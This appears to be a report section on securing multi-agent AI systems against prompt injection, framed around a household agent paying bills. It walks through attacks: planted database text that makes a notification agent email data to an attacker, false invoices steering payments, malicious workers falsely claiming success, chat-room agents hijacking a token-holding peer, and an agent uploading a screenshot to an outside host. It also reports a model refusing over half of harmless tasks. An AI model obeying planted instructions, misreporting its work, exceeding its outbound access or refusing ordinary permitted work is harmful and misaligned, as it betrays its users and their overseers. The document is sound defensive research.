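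In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted text in the applicant database with an instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans because their planning models never received the planted text. But the orchestrator put the summary, including the planted text, into its instruction to a third agent, which sends notifications. That agent treated the entire instruction as its user's words, so its planning model received the planted text and added an email to the attacker.

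Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because data becomes trusted merely by passing from one agent to another. They also prove that in any hierarchy with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data shape an agent's plan if agents can put one result into the next instruction.

Multi-CaMeL divides each message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains anything derived from a tool's output. The orchestrator can therefore write "send the content to the recipient" and supply the content and recipient separately, with their labels attached. The table shows the share of 949 attacks that succeeded against each model.

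| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL made a large difference to two of the older models, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. However, the attacks came from an established benchmark and did not adapt to the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that adaptive attackers in a large public contest succeeded against every leading model tested. Fable 5 also refused more than half of the harmless tasks when no attack was present, so it may have had fewer chances to be misled. The argument for using CaMeL with a strong model is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, even a new kind.

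These tests also ran without any rules about data. They measured whether an attacker could change the agents' steps, so they are no evidence that a false account number would be caught.

Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. On 112 tasks involving industrial equipment, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the first reduction was 13.4 points and the second was 0.85, so even the strongest models failed about 14 more tasks in every hundred. Most of the failures occurred because the model had to write the plan before seeing the data. In some runs, a worker couldn't find readings for the requested dates and returned readings for other dates, which the rest of the plan then used. The household might similarly pay last month's bill again.

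An attacker can still influence which branch of a plan the agents follow. For example, if the plan is to pay a bill at once when it is overdue and otherwise to wait, a false invoice can trigger immediate payment by making the bill look overdue. The interpreter also misses some indirect influences, so a value can keep a trusted label even though untrusted data determined it. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee applies only when each worker takes instructions from a single agent above it, so it doesn't cover workers that also share a calendar or a chat room.

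### Deciding the permitted steps in advance

ControlValve lets the orchestrator read its workers' reports but restricts what it can do in response. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, describe how it works:

1. Before the job starts, ControlValve uses the request to work out which workers may act and in what order.
2. A model writes rules for the instructions that each worker may receive, including where the data in them may come from.
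3. Each time the orchestrator calls a worker, ControlValve checks the call against the permitted order and the rules.
4. If the call fails either check, the orchestrator has to choose another worker that the permitted order allows.

If the rules for paying the water bill allowed only the mail worker and then the bills worker to act, the web worker would stay out of the job and no agent would open the false page. But if the owner wants the web worker to find the company's bank details, the rules have to allow the order mail, web, bills, which is the order the attack follows. Only a rule about the payee's account could then stop the attack, and the model that writes the rules might not include one.

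Mallick and colleagues compared ControlValve with their own design, Kaer, and with the unprotected Magentic-One orchestrator, which Triedman and colleagues had also attacked. They used 14 tasks in which an obstacle appears partway through, such as a broken document reader or a file in an unexpected format. The file-reading worker, one of six, was malicious from the start and pursued one of 14 aims, such as stealing data or ending the job early. They put each system through 820 attacks and 70 ordinary runs with each model.

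| System | GPT-5.6 Sol: attacks succeeded | Sol: tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Terra: attacks succeeded | Terra: tasks completed | DeepSeek V4 Pro: attacks succeeded | DeepSeek: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 65% | 91% | 52% | 79% | 50% | 84% |
| ControlValve, order only | 58% | 76% | 41% | 69% | 40% | 56% |
| ControlValve, order and rules | 30% | 54% | 20% | 34% | 21% | 54% |
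| Kaer | 8% | 64% | 12% | 66% | 20% | 41% |

Fixing the order helped only a little. The rules provided most of the protection, and with the two GPT models they also caused most of the loss of usefulness. With Sol, ControlValve stopped nearly every attempt to run a harmful script or damage a database. It was much worse at detecting omissions. The malicious worker got the orchestrator to leave out a necessary worker in 80% of attempts and to finish too early in 59%. In the household example, a malicious worker could do this by falsely reporting that the water bill has already been paid.

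ControlValve would probably do better in the household than these figures suggest. Mallick and colleagues chose tasks that nobody could fully plan in advance, which is where a fixed order does worst, whereas paying a monthly bill is far more predictable. They also tested it with a worker that was malicious from its first message, which is a harsher test than an honest worker that reads one bad page. And they were comparing ControlValve with a system of their own.

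Kaer lets the planner change the plan without reading what the workers write. A worker that fails chooses a reason from a fixed list, such as "information not found". The planner sees only that reason and can change the remaining steps in only seven ways, including repeating a step, adding one or giving one to another worker. Ordinary software then checks that the new plan uses only permitted tools and sends data only to permitted workers.

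To measure the effect of the fixed reasons, the researchers also tested a version where the failing worker could explain itself freely. With Sol, successful attacks rose from 63 to 199 out of 820, while the share of tasks completed rose from 64% to 74%. Free explanations helped with task completion because some tasks depended on details that no fixed reason could convey, such as where the missing data was. With Terra, though, free explanations made the system less safe and slightly less useful.

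Kaer's main weakness is that it accepts a worker's report of success without checking it. With Sol, a worker that did nothing and answered "Done" spoiled the result in 34% of attempts. A worker can also plant instructions in a successful result, which the next worker then reads, much as in boundary laundering. In runs where the malicious worker always claimed success, adding a model to check each result raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 97% with both GPT models. The defence then depends partly on a model's judgement again, but an attacker has to deceive both the checker and the next worker.

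### A narrower credential for each task

The household can also let the orchestrator ask for anything but make the workers unable to carry out unauthorised requests. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

Podala Narasimha proposes narrowing credentials whenever an agent acts for a user. A gateway exchanges the user's token for a more limited one that names both the user and the agent, and each service allows only what both are entitled to do. This would stop a junior employee from using an agent with broad access to read the managers' files. The method does little for the household, because the owner is entitled to make any payment. Podala Narasimha does not measure how many attacks the design would stop.

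The household needs credentials that depend on the task. If the owner asks for a summary of the bills, the bills worker should receive no permission to pay. This restriction would have stopped the attack on the invoice inbox that Surapani and colleagues described. If the owner asks to pay the water bill, the worker should receive permission to make one payment of up to 100 euros to the water company. The orchestrator must not choose these limits, because someone who hijacked it could make them too generous.

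*KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for companies, requires a separately issued, signed grant for each outgoing request. The action and its details must match the grant exactly, and each grant covers one attempt. A hijacked agent can propose a different payment, but it can't alter one the issuer has approved. This protects only requests that go through KedgeFlow's gateway. It also relies on the issuer to get the details right, and the issuer would sign a payment to the wrong account if it took the account number from the false page.

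### When a person has to approve

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an unsupervised agent have no more than two of these properties in any one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers a false payment, since paying a bill changes something even if no data leaks.

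Each of the household's workers can pass the test if the mail worker can't send anything out and the bills worker receives only values that the short program has checked. But an orchestrator that reads all their reports and gives them open-ended tasks has all three properties. Checking each agent separately would miss this, so the household should apply the test to everything the orchestrator can do, including through the workers.

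Meta also lets an agent exchange one property for another within a session. For example, an agent could research electricity tariffs on the web, lose its connection permanently, and only then open the household's bills to compare prices. A planted instruction may still distort its recommendation, but the agent can't send the bills anywhere. The software around the agent has to enforce the switch and prevent the agent from reversing it.

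Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to approve everything as quickly as possible, and Claude Code's users later came close to doing so. Care and expertise do not fully protect people from such mistakes; the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message in 2025 while jet-lagged. Meta warns that a design can pass the company's test and still fail because a user confirms a warning without thinking.

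The household's program can pay known companies within their limits without approval and ask only about new payees, changed accounts and unusual amounts. With sixty bills a year, that might come to five or six questions. Each question should show where the data about to move between compartments came from, for instance that the account number came from a web page today and differs from the one used for the last twelve payments.

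### Three sandboxed agents in one chat room

A person can also give instructions to several agents in a shared chat, without an orchestrator. Perot and Chen (2026) explained how to set up such a system in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, published in April 2026 on the website of gVisor, the container sandbox with a second kernel. Three agents (OpenClaw, PicoClaw and Hermes Agent) each ran in a separate gVisor sandbox and used a different model. They communicated through a private chat server. That server and the one that ran the models also had their own gVisor sandboxes. Perot and Chen call the arrangement contrived. They wanted to show that gVisor could run every part, and they did not test whether one agent could attack another.

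The chat can restore the links between the agents if they accept one another's messages. Perot and Chen set OpenClaw to accept messages from anyone and to join any room that invited it, but set Hermes to accept messages only from the human's account. PicoClaw, which could run commands and had a GitHub token, had an empty list of permitted senders. If an empty list means no restriction, as it does in OpenClaw's setting for messages between agents, a hostile web page could hijack OpenClaw and have it ask PicoClaw to misuse the token, all without breaching any of the gVisor sandboxes.

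Three agents that all accept one another's messages have six one-way paths between them. Hermes's setting removes the two that lead to Hermes, as long as Hermes ignores the other agents' messages, including those in the room's history. Perot and Chen tell readers not to use the demonstration's open settings in real deployments.

Agents also need limits on outbound access. In the demonstration, OpenClaw took a screenshot of a web page but could not display it in its own interface, so it uploaded the picture to a temporary image-hosting service and replied with the link. The page was public, so this did no harm, but an agent could do the same with a bank statement, even without an attacker's involvement.

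The household could use a shared room safely if the chat software delivered only the owner's messages to each agent. The agents could still post their results for people to read.

### Work that nobody can specify beforehand

All these designs handle a specific task, such as a water bill, better than an open-ended one, such as "deal with this month's post". The post may contain a complaint from a neighbour, a tax form and an invitation, and no form with three fields can cover them all. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by researchers who openly accept this limitation. Their patterns deliberately restrict agents so that they can't solve arbitrary tasks. Better engineering can reduce the loss of usefulness but not eliminate it, because some of the protection comes from limiting what the agents can do.

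The system could try to work out the right permissions for each request. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a user who tells an agent to comment on entry 745 in a project's issue tracker and then asks for a summary of the same entry. The comment requires permission to write in one box, and the summary requires only permission to read. Clearing the agent's memory before setting the new permissions is safe but loses what the agent has learned. If the system keeps the memory, text planted in the entry may influence the new permissions.

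Christodorescu and colleagues also point out that CaMeL and a related system, FIDES, rely on tools with a clear meaning, such as "send a payment". An agent that operates a website by clicking and typing has no such tools. A rule about mouse clicks can't distinguish a payment from a search, so the check has to happen elsewhere, for instance on the messages the browser sends to the site.

A different problem with labels is that distrust spreads. A summary of ten documents becomes untrusted if even one of them is. If each document independently has a 10% chance of being untrusted, the summary has a 65% chance. An agent that keeps notes for months will eventually have hardly any trusted notes left. Its rules will then either block ordinary work or require the owner to answer so many questions that they answer without thinking.

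A system with labels therefore needs a way to make some data trusted again. Mallick and colleagues describe the established method, called endorsement. A trusted check reduces the data to a narrow form, such as a yes or no, a number or an item from a fixed list. The household's program can safely use a payee's name from an email this way. An attacker can still choose the wrong payee, but only from five companies that the household already pays. Endorsing a whole paragraph would be far riskier, because a paragraph can contain instructions.

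For open-ended work, the household could use an agent that reads widely but can't act. It could read the whole month's post, including any private letters the household is willing to expose, and list suggested actions on a screen that doesn't load links or images. It would be as isolated as the agent that summarises medical letters, and it couldn't give tasks to the other workers. The owner would start each action separately, and payments would still go through the program with its fixed list. Planted text could make the suggestions misleading or incomplete, so the owner would need to check the original letter before doing anything expensive.
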